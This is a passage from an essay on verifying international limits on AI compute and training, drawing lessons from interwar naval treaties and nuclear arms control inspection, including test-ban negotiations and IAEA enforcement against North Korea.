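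How much doubt to accept is a political decision. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but no scientific result established how many inspections were enough. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

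Daley expects a similar dispute over compute. A government that fears espionage will restrict the data it gives inspectors, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement will cite that doubt to demand more access, which will increase the fear of espionage. Better AI analysis can make the dispute worse, because it also helps inspectors infer secrets from harmless-looking records. Daley suggests testing in advance both what a monitoring system can detect and what else it reveals, so that negotiators can debate measured error rates.

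### Where the naval comparison breaks down

The powers kept 70 capital ships in 1922, few enough for navies to watch each one. Inspectors would always have discrepancies to investigate with AI chips, because there are millions of them and they could not be watched one by one.

A false tonnage figure implicated the government that owned the ship, but AI chips mostly belong to companies. A company could break the cap without its government's knowledge or with its quiet approval, and foreign inspectors might not be able to tell which. However, an honest government could punish its own company, and a prosecution at home would be much safer than a dispute between states. The Scher draft would require each country to pass laws to punish banned research.

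Data centres also do a lot of harmless work. When a navy scrapped a battleship, it lost only military strength, but a government that shut down a data centre might interrupt hospitals and businesses. That risk would make other countries more reluctant to impose penalties.

The biggest difference in responding to a violation is that software can be copied. Other navies could watch a country scrap an illegal battleship, but nobody could be sure that a country had deleted every copy of an illegal model. An overweight cruiser also stayed overweight, so a navy that missed the violation one year could find it the next. *Gorizia* had been in service for more than four years when it reached Gibraltar. But inspectors might have only days to stop a training run.

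### What nuclear verification adds

The naval treaties had no routine inspections, so the evidence on how well inspection works comes from nuclear agreements. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed three kinds: agreements not to acquire nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. It found that the strongest widely used verification system for each kind had no known major failures and had detected the few known attempts at serious violations.

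Earlier, weaker verification systems did fail. International inspectors at first concentrated on the nuclear sites that countries had declared, and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection, and governments responded by giving inspectors wider powers. Baker notes that all the strongest systems developed from weaker ones, and recommends starting AI verification with an incomplete system whose powers governments could quickly expand. With enough preparation, Baker thinks, the main difficulties of AI verification would be no worse than those governments managed in nuclear arms control.

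This record has some of the same problems as Burns and Urquidi's comparison. Nobody can count violations that inspectors never found. Accepting the strongest inspections for secret nuclear sites is also voluntary, so the countries with the most to hide may refuse them. Chips also differ from uranium and plutonium in that they don't give off radiation that inspectors can detect.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They commonly warn that AI changes faster than nuclear technology, depends more on private companies and lacks the shared sense of danger that followed Hiroshima. Hatz still finds the comparison useful for describing strategic problems, identifying policies that would not work and taking ambitious proposals seriously. Many of the works also cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's difficulty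 with enforcement. In 1992 its inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium declaration did not match their samples. North Korea refused them access to two suspected sites, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.
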